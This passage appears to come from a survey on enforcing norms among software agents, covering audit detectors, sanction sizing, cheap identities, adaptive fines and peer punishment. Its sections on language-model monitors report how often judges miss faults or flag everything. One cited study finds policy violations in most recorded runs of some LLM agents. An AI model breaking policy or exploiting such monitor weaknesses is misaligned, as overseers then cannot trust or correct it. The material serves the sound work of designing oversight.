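Enforcement is perfect in this setting because a fifth of submissions are bad no matter how thoroughly agents check. Checking therefore remains worthwhile, somebody volunteers, and every post gets checked. The proof assumes a large population of patient agents and checks that never miss. It does not rule out a second equilibrium in which nobody volunteers, so the designer has to announce the intended equilibrium and ask agents to follow it.

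When violations are strategic, a bad post that gets through is worth κ > 1 to its author, and a good post is worth 1. As the first section explained, checkers would stop checking if enforcement were perfect, because they would have nothing to find. The mechanism therefore leaves some posts unchecked by ordering a check with probability 1 − 1/κ after an agent submits a post. A bad post gets through with probability 1/κ, so its average value is κ × 1/κ = 1, the same as a good post's.

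Agents are then indifferent between submitting good and bad posts. The designer can choose a small target share of bad submissions, β\*, and pay 1/β\* tokens for each bad post caught. With a target of 1%, the reward is 100 tokens. The target must be above zero, so the designer has to ask agents to submit bad posts at that rate.

Indifferent agents may drift away from the target share of bad posts, β\*, which is set above zero. The system corrects this with a small feedback loop that tracks the measured share, β. If β is well off target, the probability of a check becomes 1 − β\*/(βκ). Suppose κ = 2 and the target is 1%, so that the system normally checks half of all posts. If bad posts rise to 2%, it checks 75%, and the average value of a bad post falls to 0.5. If bad posts drop to 0.5%, it stops checking until their share rises again.

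The simulations show that the currency is stable, which the mechanism needs, but they don't test whether self-interested agents would behave as the theory predicts. With 1,000 agents, two tokens per agent on average, k = 5 and b = 0.2, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the predicted one over a million rounds. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times as big, which may be tolerable according to the paper. Starting from an extreme distribution, the system settled within about five rounds per agent. However, the simulated agents were programmed to follow the volunteering rule, and the reported measurements concern tokens, not violations.

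The design handles some kinds of cheating. New agents start with no tokens, so they gain nothing by leaving and rejoining under a new name. Random selection makes it hard for two friends to arrange to check each other's posts, though according to the 2018 paper, a group may still gain if one member happens to draw another's bad post and lets it through. The mechanism also requires violations that a checker can easily prove. For communities such as Wikipedia, where people may reasonably disagree about a borderline edit, *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) combines tokens with peer prediction, a family of methods that reward judges according to how their reports relate to those of other judges.

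### Noticing that violations have risen

The loop's estimate of the share of violators has to come from a noisy count of flags, whoever does the checking. In the computing service, 10 violators produce 2.56 flags a round on average, 20 produce 4.32, and 40 produce 7.84. The owner wants an alarm soon after violations rise, and few false alarms.

A fixed threshold applies to one round at a time. A moving window adds up the flags from the last several rounds. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, keeps a running score. Each round it adds the number of flags, subtracts 3, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. Flags average 2.56 a round in normal times, so the score stays near zero. Once violations have doubled, flags average 4.32 a round and the score climbs by about 1.3 a round.

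The table compares one version of each rule, assuming the service draws its audits independently. The threshold and CUSUM figures are averages. The window figures show when the expected total exceeds the limit.

| Detector | Alarm when | False alarms with 5% in violation | Rounds to notice 10% | Rounds to notice 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 7 or more flags in a round | one per 103 rounds | 7.7 | 1.5 |
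| Moving window | 37 or more flags in ten rounds | in just over 1% of rounds, in clusters | about 7 | about 3 |
| CUSUM | the score reaches 7 | one per 106 rounds | 5.8 | 2.0 |

CUSUM is better at noticing a modest, lasting rise, because it accumulates evidence that the threshold discards every round. The threshold is slightly quicker when violations quadruple. The window is easy to explain to the agents, but it is slow to forget. If violations double for ten rounds and then return to normal at once, its expected total stays above the line for about three more rounds, during which the loop corrects a problem that no longer exists. (Such lags can make a loop unstable, which a later section takes up.)

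Every detector trades speed against false alarms. If the owner lowers the fixed threshold from 7 flags to 6, the average time to notice a doubling falls from 7.7 rounds to 3.9, but false alarms come every 29 rounds instead of every 103. Which setting is better depends on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm every 29 rounds is acceptable if it only prompts the owner to look at the load meter, but not if it doubles everybody's fines.

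### Why success makes flags less reliable

An alarm concerns the whole population. A fine concerns one agent, and for that the owner needs to know how likely it is that a flagged agent really broke the norm. If π is the share of agents in violation, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

When 5% of agents are in violation, a round of audits produces 1.8 correct flags and 0.76 mistaken ones, so about 70% of flags are correct. If sanctions reduce violations to 1%, a round produces 0.36 correct flags and 0.79 mistaken ones, so only about 31% are correct. The monitor is as accurate as before, but it has fewer violators to find and slightly more compliant agents to flag by mistake. The correct share drops below half when violations fall under about 2.2%, which is still inside the owner's tolerance band of 2% to 8%.

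The share of a monitor's flags that are correct in one population is therefore a poor guide to the share in another, because violation rates vary widely. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) labelled recorded runs of language-model agents and found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by one model and 151 of 163 by another on the same benchmark, but in only 8 of 60 runs by a third model on a different benchmark. With the computing service's error rates, more than 99% of flags would be correct for the first model and about 87% for the third.

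### How accurate language-model monitors are

The computing service's error rates are only assumptions. Several groups have recently measured how well language models judge other agents' conduct, and the results depend heavily on what the model reads and what it is told to do.

Mohammadi ran the most carefully controlled of these tests. A scripted agent followed the procedure perfectly at a simulated support desk, and a program then inserted a single fault into some of its runs. This gave 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, with each run's status known with certainty. The judges were two small open models, well behind the best now available.

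| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, reads request and final reply | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |
| Eight fixed rules, no language model | 67% | 0% |

The smaller model has the best hit rate, but it is useless as a detector because it flags everything. The reply-only judge is also misleading on faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on matched clean runs from the hit rate, which gives zero for those faults.

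The step-by-step judge caught every fault that left the reply unchanged, but it was poor at checking the reply itself. When the program added one of four invented promises to the customer, the judge flagged one of the promises every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts.

The step-by-step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of its flags would be correct, compared with about 9% for the reply-only judge. If only 1% of runs were faulty, the step-by-step judge's lower figure would fall to roughly 19%. Bringing the upper limit on its false-alarm rate down to 0.1% would take about 3,700 clean runs without a false alarm, so anyone who plans to sanction agents based on a model's judgements should devote much of their testing to innocent behaviour.

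More information does not always improve detection. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a language model read full transcripts, including every tool call, along with the source code of the official grader. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader caught (44%). With the server's audit logs added, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The grader found the violations by matching the parameters of tool calls against fixed rules. The model did not do this reliably from text, and it sometimes justified the agent's actions. This is compatible with Wu and Gong's result, because Sentinel also runs its checks as code once it has the missing facts.

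*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 60,000 items for judging whether a sequence of actions complies with a policy. It found that existing general-purpose safety filters generalise poorly from spotting harmful content to this task, and that its own small model, trained for the purpose, did better. For the computing service, it makes sense to use code to compare consumption with the quota and to keep language models for rules that no program can check, such as a requirement that a job's stated purpose be honest.

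### Second checks and appeals

The least resource-intensive remedy for unreliable flags is to check them again before imposing a sanction. If 1% of agents are in violation and a second audit has the same error rates as the first, with independent errors, the share of correct flags rises from 31% to 95%. However, the combined hit rate falls from 90% to 81%, and each round requires a little over one extra audit.

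It is difficult to make the second check independent of the first. If half of the wrongly flagged agents also fail the second audit because the same faulty meter feeds both, the share of correct flags reaches only 45%. For this reason, asking one model the same question repeatedly is a doubtful second check. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from the step-by-step judge, which cost more and brought no measurable gain. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a guard that uses the same model for two different tasks. In the first pass, the model must quote the policy clause and the evidence, and a program confirms that the quotation exists. In the second, the model looks for particular mistakes, such as treating an optional instruction as binding or applying a rule to an agent it does not cover. This seems more promising than repetition, though a model that misreads a clause once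 may well misread it again.

Another option is to wait for a second flag in a later round. A compliant agent has a 0.4% chance of being flagged in any round and, if its errors are independent, less than a 0.1% chance of two or more flags in ten rounds. An agent that violates the quota every round has a 56% chance of two or more flags over the same period. But an agent that alternates between good and bad conduct may stay under the limit.

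Appeals add evidence that the service may not have, such as the agent's own record of its jobs. They matter most when violations are rare, because most sanctions then fall on compliant agents. With 1% of agents in violation and no second check, 100 rounds would bring sanctions against about 79 compliant agents and 36 violators. Rerunning the audit on the same log would repeat many of its errors, so the reviewer should use a different source. If appeals are free, violators will appeal too, but a deposit refunded after a successful appeal would discourage some of them.

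The reviewer has the most time per flag when flags are least reliable. When 1% of agents are in violation, there are on average 1.2 flags a round, so a reviewer who can examine three can check almost all of them. At 20%, there are more flags than the reviewer can examine, but 92% of them are correct, so checking a sample is enough.

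## Setting the size and course of sanctions

Once the service confirms a flag, it has to decide what happens to the agent. The quota rule charges the agent F credits, but F does not have a value yet, and a fine is only one of the sanctions the service could impose.

### Kinds of sanction

Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016) sort sanctions along six dimensions in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*. The right-hand column applies their scheme to the computing service.

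| Dimension | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance, enablement | A fine punishes, a suspension incapacitates, and a warning that explains the quota guides |
| Issuer | Formal or informal | The service imposes a fine; other agents refuse to trade with an overuser |
| Locus | Self-directed or other-directed | An agent cuts its own job list after an overrun; the service cuts it |
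| Mode | Direct or indirect | A fine takes credits at once; a bad rating costs the agent future partners |
| Polarity | Positive or negative | A larger quota after 50 clean rounds; a fine |
| Discernability | Noticeable or unnoticeable | An announced fine; a silent drop in queue priority |

Mode covers the usual division between material sanctions, which take resources, and reputational ones, which work through what others do later. Some legal theorists add an "informational" sanction, in which violators unintentionally reveal something about themselves. Nardin and colleagues leave it out because it isn't a reaction to the violation. They do count a written warning as a sanction, one that provides guidance.

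Discernability is easy to overlook. If the service silently moves an overuser to the back of the queue, the agent sees only slow jobs and has no reason to connect them with its quota. The delay may protect the other agents, but it can't teach the overuser to stay within its quota.

The same violation can reasonably lead to different sanctions, or to none. In one of the paper's examples, three neighbours sell their solar power jointly, and Mary's panel fails because she neglected its servicing. John overlooks the failure because she has been reliable before. Joseph, who has no such experience of her, follows the usual practice and tells others that she is an unreliable partner. The process model supports such decisions with two data stores, *De Jure*, which holds the norms and the sanctions that may follow each violation, and *De Facto*, which records past sanctions and their outcomes. *De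 Facto* might show, for instance, that the agents the service suspended last month came back under new names.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters an agent if violating leaves it no better off than complying. Let a be the audit rate, h the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and g the gain from a violation. A violator expects to pay a × h × F per round. If compliant agents never paid anything, the condition would be

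a h F ≥ g

and the fine would have to be at least 5 / (0.2 × 0.9), or 27.8 credits. But a compliant agent also expects to pay a × f × F, so only the difference between the two deters:

a (h − f) F ≥ g, which gives F ≥ 5 / (0.2 × 0.88) ≈ 28.4 credits.

The correction is small here because the service's audits are good. With Mohammadi's reply-only judge, which flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones, the fine would have to be about 89 credits. With the smaller judge, which flagged nearly everything, no fine would work, because complying would not reduce an agent's expected fine.

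Polinsky and Shavell's (2008) survey of the economics of enforcement, *law, public enforcement of*, derives the same result for courts. Lowering the hit rate by one percentage point weakens deterrence exactly as much as raising the false alarm rate by one. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note that standard theory therefore treats convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty as equivalent, but the two errors are equivalent only in their effect on deterrence. At the set point of 5%, a fine of 28.4 credits takes about 51 credits a round from violators and 22 from agents that complied. Polinsky and Shavell add that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part, and an agent that earns very little from the service might well leave.

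The condition fixes only the product of the audit rate and the fine. The economist Gary Becker concluded in 1968 that the fine should be as large as possible, since the authority can then save money by inspecting less. The service could cut its audits from 40 a round to 10 and charge 114 credits. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons to stop well short of the maximum, among them that people dislike risk and regard very high penalties for minor acts as unfair. A sanction loop has a further reason, which is that audits are also its sensor. With 10 audits a round, a persistent violator would go 22 rounds on average before its first flag, and the owner would have to judge the state of the whole population from 0.64 flags a round. (A higher fine can also change how often inspectors choose to look, which a later section takes up.)

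Economists usually set the fine at the harm a violation does divided by the probability of detection, so that people violate only when they gain more than others lose. If an overrun costs the other agents 2 credits in delays, that fine is about 11 credits, and every agent in the example will overrun and pay it. On a quiet night this is sensible, because the computing would otherwise go to waste. But when 40 agents overrun at once, the machines are full, and one more overrun does much more than 2 credits of harm. An owner who wants to hold violations near 5% has to base the fine on the violator's gain instead of the harm.

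The example also makes deterrence look more abrupt than it is. Every agent gains exactly 5 credits from a violation, so they all profit if the fine is below 28.4 and none do if it is above. When gains vary, raising the fine gradually reduces the share of agents that find a violation worthwhile.

### When a larger fine has no effect

If an agent can abandon its account and register a new one for 10 credits, it will not pay a fine of 28.4. The most it can lose is 10 credits, however large F is, so the owner has to compensate by auditing more often, with a ≥ 5 / (0.88 × 10), or about 0.57.

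The same calculation applies to an agent that has only 15 credits and no prospect of earning more, and to an agent whose software ignores credits.

| The most the agent can lose | Audit rate needed | Audits per round |
|---|---|---|
| 28.4 credits or more | 0.20 | 40 |
| 15 credits (all it has) | 0.38 | 76 |
| 10 credits (the price of a new account) | 0.57 | 114 |
| 5.7 credits | 1.00 | 200 |
| Nothing that affects its decisions | None is enough | – |

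The alternative to more audits is to make a new identity more expensive. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyses a large population whose members meet at random, can see each other's records, and can change names for free. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built up a record. The computing service could impose dues by giving new accounts a reduced quota. If this costs an account 2 credits a round for ten rounds, the cost of starting again rises from 10 credits to 30, which is more than the fine of 28.4, so the fine works again.

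These dues also fall on honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that this is unavoidable as long as agents can get new names for free: if players occasionally make mistakes, or a few are malicious, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than one in which everybody distrusts newcomers. An entry fee avoids the distrust but keeps out anyone who would gain little from joining. A refundable deposit has a milder version of the same problem, because some agents can't tie up the money.

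Their own proposal is a certificate that each person can obtain only once for a given community, and that reveals nothing about who the person is. Members can then stay anonymous but cannot shed a bad record. For software, the certificate would have to belong to the owner rather than the program, since an owner can always start another program.

Charging owners also addresses the problem of agents with limited funds. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the law fines only an employee who can't pay in full, the employee and employer together escape part of the penalty, so the employer should pay the rest. The service could likewise bill an agent's owner for whatever the agent can't pay, if it knows who the owner is.

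Neither remedy helps with an agent that does not respond to losses. The sanction then has to incapacitate the agent rather than deter it, by suspending it so that it can't overrun. A deterrent fine has to grow as detection becomes less likely, but the right length of a suspension does not depend on the chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell would continue the suspension for as long as the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. The service also has to count the legitimate work it loses while the agent is suspended, so the suspension should end when the owner has repaired the program.

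### Flat penalties, ladders and first warnings

A flat fine of 28.4 credits is simple, but an agent that has decided to overrun pays the same for 5 extra units as for 50, so it may as well take 50. Heavier sanctions for worse acts give even a violator some reason to hold back, which economists call marginal deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell warn that this can conflict with deterring violations altogether. If agents can escape any loss above 10 credits, leaving room for heavier fines on large overruns requires setting the fines for small overruns so low that small overruns become attractive.

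Sanctions can also rise with an agent's record of violations. Graduated sanctions are a recurring feature in Ostrom's work on fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities have managed successfully for generations. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a list of her findings, states that violators "are likely to receive graduated sanctions", depending on the seriousness and context of the offence. This evidence does not isolate the effect of graduated sanctions, because it comes from institutions that lasted and that tended to share other features, including monitors who answered to the users and cheap local ways to settle disputes. Members of those communities also could not escape their records by returning under a new identity.

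In theory, escalating sanctions for repeat violations is justified only under some conditions. According to Polinsky and Shavell, escalation has no purpose if a single fine already deters perfectly. But authorities usually tolerate some violations to save on enforcement.
Taking an agent's record into account then gives an agent with a first offence more to fear from a second, and helps authorities identify the agents most likely to violate again.

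The strongest reason to start with a mild sanction is that many flags result from mistakes, either by the monitor or by the agent. Suppose the service only warns an agent at its first flag, fines it for every later one, and clears all records every 25 rounds. A compliant agent averages 0.1 flags in that time and rarely gets more than one, so the warning eliminates about 95% of wrongful fines. An agent that violates in every round averages 4.5 flags and still pays 3.5 fines, so the fine has to rise from 28.4 credits to about 36 to deter it as strongly as before. If the overruns come from a faulty update that the owner would gladly repair, a warning corrects them as well as a fine would.

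However, the 36 credits deter only an agent that chooses between always violating and never violating. A more calculating agent overruns until it receives the warning, behaves well until the service clears its record, and then starts again. It averages 5.5 violations every 25 rounds, worth about 28 credits, and pays almost nothing for them. If all 200 agents did this, an average of 44 would be in violation at any time, more than the 40 at which the machines reach capacity.

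Clearing a record only after ten clean audits, which take about 50 rounds, would bring the average down to around 20 violators. That is an improvement, though still outside the tolerance band. Cheap identities make matters worse, because a new account costs 10 credits and comes with a fresh warning, during which the agent can expect to gain 28. It therefore seems wise to treat the warning as something an account earns through a period of good conduct, and to withhold it for large overruns. (A later section describes a test of a four-step ladder on language-model firms.)

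### A way back

A restorative path is a declared way for a sanctioned agent to return to good standing. Friedman and Resnick's model contains a very short one. Two players earn 1 each if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Under one strategy that works when names are fixed, a player who breaks the convention in one round must cooperate in the next while everyone cheats them, and is then back in good standing.

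A player who cheats therefore gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, receiving −1 instead of 1. Players comply if they have at least an even chance of still being in the game for that round. They also have a reason to accept the penalty round, since deviating again would prolong the punishment.

The same paper describes the opposite extreme, in which a single deviation by anyone makes everyone cheat forever. In theory this also produces complete cooperation, even when names are free, but one accidental deviation ends it. In the computing service, where audits wrongly flag 0.8 agents a round in a fully compliant population, a false flag would trigger this penalty within two rounds on average. Permanently banning each flagged agent would remove agents more gradually, but even if no agent ever violated the quota, half of them would be gone after about 173 rounds.

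Another problem with a permanent penalty is that it can't deter an agent that remains after receiving it. Suppose the heaviest sanction available is to put an agent permanently at the back of the queue. Once the service has done this, the agent still gains 5 credits from every overrun but faces no further penalty, so F is zero for that agent. The deterrence condition still holds for everybody else. A permanent penalty makes sense only if it incapacitates the agent and the agent can't return under another name.

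A restorative path also has to cost less than a new identity, or agents will abandon their accounts. New accounts cost 10 credits, which leaves little room for a fine followed by probation. The owner can make room by giving established accounts a privilege, such as a larger quota worth 20 credits over time. An agent that leaves then loses 30 credits in total, so it will pay a fine of 28.4 and stay. This works only if the agent gets the privilege back after paying. If a violation cancelled it permanently, abandoning the account would again cost just 10 credits.

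Good standing can be valuable enough to distort behaviour. Friedman and Resnick report that after a mix-up on the auction site eBay, a seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. The payment was generous compensation, but the deal would also have kept the episode out of the seller's record.

An agent can report its own violation before anyone detects it. Polinsky and Shavell recommend charging violators who report themselves slightly less than the fine they would otherwise expect. If the service sets its fine at 30 credits and the chance of detection is 0.18, a silent violator expects to pay 0.18 × 30 = 5.4. Charging 5.3 for a reported overrun makes reporting cheaper than silence, but still exceeds the 5 credits the agent gained by overrunning, so deliberate overruns lose money. The service also learns of the problem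 early, without having to detect it. Self-reporting is still subject to the limits on fines, because agents report only to avoid a larger expected fine. An agent that can escape for 10 credits expects to lose only 1.8 by keeping quiet, so it has no reason to report and pay 5.3.

### Sanctions that adjust as they run

All these calculations use the gain from a violation, which the owner of a real service would rarely know. *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) explains that any fixed penalty is difficult to set because it must be strong enough to discourage violations without seriously damaging the system as a whole. Several research groups have let the system search for the right size of penalty.

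*Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework* (Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, 2009) attaches a fine to every obligation in a contract, starting at zero. After each step of the simulation, the fine rises by 0.1 if violations exceeded a tolerated level and otherwise falls by 0.01. The gradual decreases repeatedly test whether a lower fine would be enough. Since one increase offsets ten decreases, violations should exceed the tolerated level in roughly one step out of eleven once the fine has settled.

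They set the tolerated level nominally at 10% of the agents but adjust it for obligations that only a few agents face in a given step. Their formula puts the limit just under 10% when every agent faces the obligation and close to 25% when very few do, so rarely used clauses are enforced less strictly.

They tested the rule on 10,000 agents over 1,000 steps, varying the agents' attitudes to risk and their willingness to comply without a threat. Fines settled in every contract they report. In one contract, two parties owed each other something, and each had a duty to make amends if it defaulted. Agents that reasoned ahead expected their partners to default, so they defaulted first. Once the fines for failing to make amends had risen far enough, fines on the original promises became unnecessary, which suggests that enforcing the duty to make amends may be enough.

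The assumptions are generous in that the system detects every violation, enforcement is free, and agents can't escape a fine, for instance because they have paid a deposit. The population stays the same throughout. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira believe the rule would adapt quickly to a changing population, but they did not test this. At their step size, the computing service would need 284 rounds to raise its fine from zero to 28.4 credits. If new accounts cost 10 credits, the rule would keep raising the fine long after doing so had stopped having any effect, and would later lower it at a tenth of the speed.

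In *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011) raise the penalty by 0.1 if the number of defectors exceeds a tolerance and has not fallen since the previous step. They lower it by 0.1 if the number has fallen or is below the tolerance. They also compare "punishment", which only makes the defector worse off, with a "sanction", which adds the message that the act broke a norm.

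Their agents repeatedly play a game in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and cheating a cooperator pays 5, so a penalty above 2 should make cooperation the better choice. The social cost in the study is the number of penalties per step multiplied by their average size:

| | Fixed penalty of 5 | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 24.4 | 10.9 |
| Sanction | 7.9 | 4.3 |

Adjustment cuts the cost by 55% for punishment and 46% for sanctions. (The paper's text gives 66% and 56%, which do not match its averages.) With punishment, the whole reduction comes from imposing fewer penalties, since the average penalty was slightly larger than the fixed penalty of 5. This is because the penalty moves in a cycle, shrinking when defectors become rare until defecting is profitable again, then having to grow when defectors return.

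The message damped this cycle and made the population more robust to new free riders. When Villatoro and colleagues added free riders at step 5,000, the population that used sanctions maintained high cooperation with as many as 200 of them. Under punishment alone, 100 were enough to make cooperation collapse.

Much of the message's advantage follows from how the researchers built the agents. Each agent keeps a measure of how important the norm is, and a sanction raises it three times as much as a plain punishment. The researchers tuned these weights with data from experiments on people, so the result is more credible for people than for software in general. An agent with no such measure would react only to the penalty. Still, a sentence explaining which norm the agent broke is very easy to send, and some language models may respond to it. The agents also ignored their own costs when deciding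 whether to penalise others, which the next section discusses.

Both rules react to the number of violations and assume that fewer is better. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, drops that assumption. In its example, cars on a ring road face a €100 fine for exceeding 50 km/h and a €20 fine for driving too close together, and the city's goals are short journey times and few halted cars. The system learns from traffic data whether obeying each norm serves those goals in current conditions, such as heavy traffic or an obstacle on the road, and revises the fines accordingly. In simulations, it quickly found the best fines.

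The system chooses the new fines using an estimate of the most that each type of driver would pay to speed or to tailgate. The deterrence condition depends on this figure, which the other two systems approach by trial and error. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume the estimate is accurate and leave inaccurate estimates to future work. Drivers who knew that the city used their past behaviour to set fines would have some reason to mislead it.

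## Deciding who enforces and who pays for it

Someone has to find each violation and impose the fine, and that work costs money. So far, the computing service has done all of this work as a central enforcer. It could instead leave the work to peers, meaning other agents that punish an overuser at their own expense. Or it could have all agents pay in advance into a fund that hires an enforcer.

| | Central enforcer | Peers at their own cost | Prepaid fund |
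|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The same whether or not anyone overruns | Almost nothing while everyone complies; otherwise it falls on the few that punish | A steady fee for every agent |
| Speed | Waits for the next audit | Immediate, if a witness is willing | Waits for the next audit |
| Scale | Limited by the enforcer's budget and view of the system | More agents bring more witnesses, but each has less reason to act | Income grows with membership |
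| Single point of failure | The enforcer | None | The fund and whoever it hires |
| Likely abuse | Favouritism and bribes | Punishing compliant agents; false ratings in retaliation | Misuse of the money |

Researchers disagree about whether a system needs a central enforcer. Yan and colleagues consider central enforcement impractical in large, highly distributed systems. But Haynes, Luck and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering the emergence of norms*, draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to argue that without an official agency, punishment depends on social pressure and is haphazard. They don't think that obliging witnesses to punish makes up for this. The disagreement is partly about what the enforcer can observe. The computing service can audit anybody because it owns the logs, but nobody has that kind of access across a network of devices with a thousand owners.

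### Paying for enforcement out of fines

Suppose each audit costs the service 1 credit, so its 40 audits a round cost 40 credits. With 5% of agents in violation and a fine of 28.4 credits, the service collects about 73 credits a round, which more than covers the audits. If every agent complied, its only income would be about 23 credits in fines from false alarms, about 17 short of the cost of the audits.

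Fines cover the audits only while more than about 1.7% of agents are in violation. An enforcer funded by fines therefore runs out of money as violations fall, and it also profits from every false alarm. A flat fee of 0.2 credits per agent per round covers the same 40 audits and removes both problems. The fines can then go back to the agents in equal shares or pay for appeals.

### Second-order free riding

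Peer punishment needs no budget, but it relies on agents volunteering to punish. Each overrun costs the other 199 agents about 2 credits in delays, or 0.01 credits each. If punishing an overuser costs 1 credit and prevents ten later overruns, those agents save 20 credits in total, but the one that paid for the punishment saves only 0.1.

Each agent would therefore like somebody else to do the punishing. Economists call this second-order free riding. A first-order free rider breaks the norm, while a second-order free rider keeps it but leaves enforcement to others. The problem gets worse as the group grows. In a group of five, the punisher's share of the same saving would be 5 credits, well above the 1 credit that punishing costs. This may be partly why informal enforcement works in villages. Paying peers in tokens for the violations they catch, as in the content-posting system described earlier,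 is one way around the problem.

A fund has free riders too, since every agent would prefer that others paid the fee, but they are easier to find. Whoever runs the fund can see at the start of each round who has paid, whereas an agent that never punishes looks just like a willing punisher until somebody breaks the norm. The service can refuse jobs from agents that haven't paid, which is regimentation applied to the fee. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared the two arrangements in an evolutionary model. Pooled punishment prevailed over peer punishment only if the group also punished members who didn't pay in.

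### Axelrod's norms game and metanorms game

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated 20 players to study whether peer enforcement could arise by itself. Each player has two traits. Boldness determines how much risk of being seen a player will accept when it defects, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defector it sees. Each player gets four chances to defect per generation, each with a random probability S that any given player will see the defection.

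| Event | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A player defects | +3 to the defector, −1 to each of the others |
| A witness punishes the defector | −9 to the defector, −2 to the witness |
| Metanorms game only: a player punishes a witness that let the defector off | −9 to that witness, −2 to the punisher |

After each generation, the highest scorers leave two copies of themselves, average players leave one, and the lowest scorers leave none. Random mutation then changes a few traits.

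Very little vengefulness is enough to deter defection. If S is the chance that each other player sees a defection and V is the average vengefulness, a defector expects to lose 19 × S × V × 9 = 171SV points to punishment. With V at one half, a defector gains on average only if S is below about 0.035. But a punisher loses 2 points each time it punishes, and players that never punish benefit equally from the deterrence, so vengeful players tend to leave fewer copies. Only one of Axelrod's five 100-generation runs produced even a partial norm against defection. Two ended with little boldness and little vengefulness, and the other two ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness.

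A metanorm is a norm about enforcing other norms, in this case a requirement to punish those who fail to punish defectors. If 18 other players might punish a witness for letting a defector off, the witness expects to lose 18 × S × V × 9 = 162SV by doing nothing, compared with 2 by punishing. Here S is the chance that each player sees the lapse, V is the chance that a player who sees it punishes it, and 9 is the loss from each punishment. With S at one half, the witness loses less by punishing whenever V is above about 0.025. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs of this game.

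The same arithmetic shows that the result is fragile. At V = 0 nobody punishes a lenient witness, so witnesses have no reason to start punishing defectors. A metanorm can therefore sustain enforcement but can't create it. Axelrod also used a single trait for both kinds of punishment, which rules out players that punish defectors but not lenient witnesses. Such a player would save 2 points each time it let a lenient witness go. If the model allowed these players, the free riding would move from punishing defectors to punishing lenient witnesses.

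Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and found that they could get the opposite results by running it for longer, changing some parameters slightly, or changing arbitrary assumptions. One plausible reason is that nobody defects in a population with a well-established norm, so vengefulness doesn't affect payoffs. Mutation can then reduce vengefulness until nobody punishes a bold player who appears. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a mathematical note, explains that without mutation, any population in which everyone had the same strategy would stay that way forever, so the outcome would depend on the starting population.

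Mahmoud and colleagues object that Axelrod's agents know too much, since they observe every violation and punishment and can copy the private strategies of others. In their version, agents learn from their own experience instead, and an agent can punish a witness for letting a violation go only if it saw the violation itself. Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest that the collapse of norms under peer enforcement could explain why societies turn to a central authority.

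A recent test with language models supports metanorms less than it first appears to. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) had eight agents running on Llama-3-70B split restaurant bills, so ordering an expensive meal shifted part of its cost to the others. Some agents were "moralists", which punished defectors and agents that didn't punish them. Others cooperated only after being punished. Agents could switch to the strategy of an agent with a higher payoff.

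When the prompt didn't specify the size of the penalties, the reluctant cooperators took over. When it said that a punishment reduced the target's payoff by three or six times as much as the punisher's, the reluctant cooperators died out, and moralists or ordinary punishers replaced them. But each agent was told which strategy to follow, so this is mostly evidence that the model follows instructions. There were also only six simulations, one for each condition, and each lasted ten rounds.

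### What people do when they can punish

People punish more than the free-riding argument predicts. The standard experiment is a public goods game. In each round, four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets back only 0.4. In the version with punishment, a player can then pay 1 token to reduce another player's total by 3.

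The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) found that letting group members pay to punish each other sustained cooperation. In a 2002 experiment, they reshuffled the groups so that a punisher never met the same person again, and people still paid to punish. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gives human benchmarks for final-round contributions of 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

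The size of this benefit depends on whom people punish. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game in 16 cities around the world. In some of them, participants often punished people who had contributed more than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishments. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. A designer who relies on peer enforcement therefore needs to know whom the peers are likely to punish.

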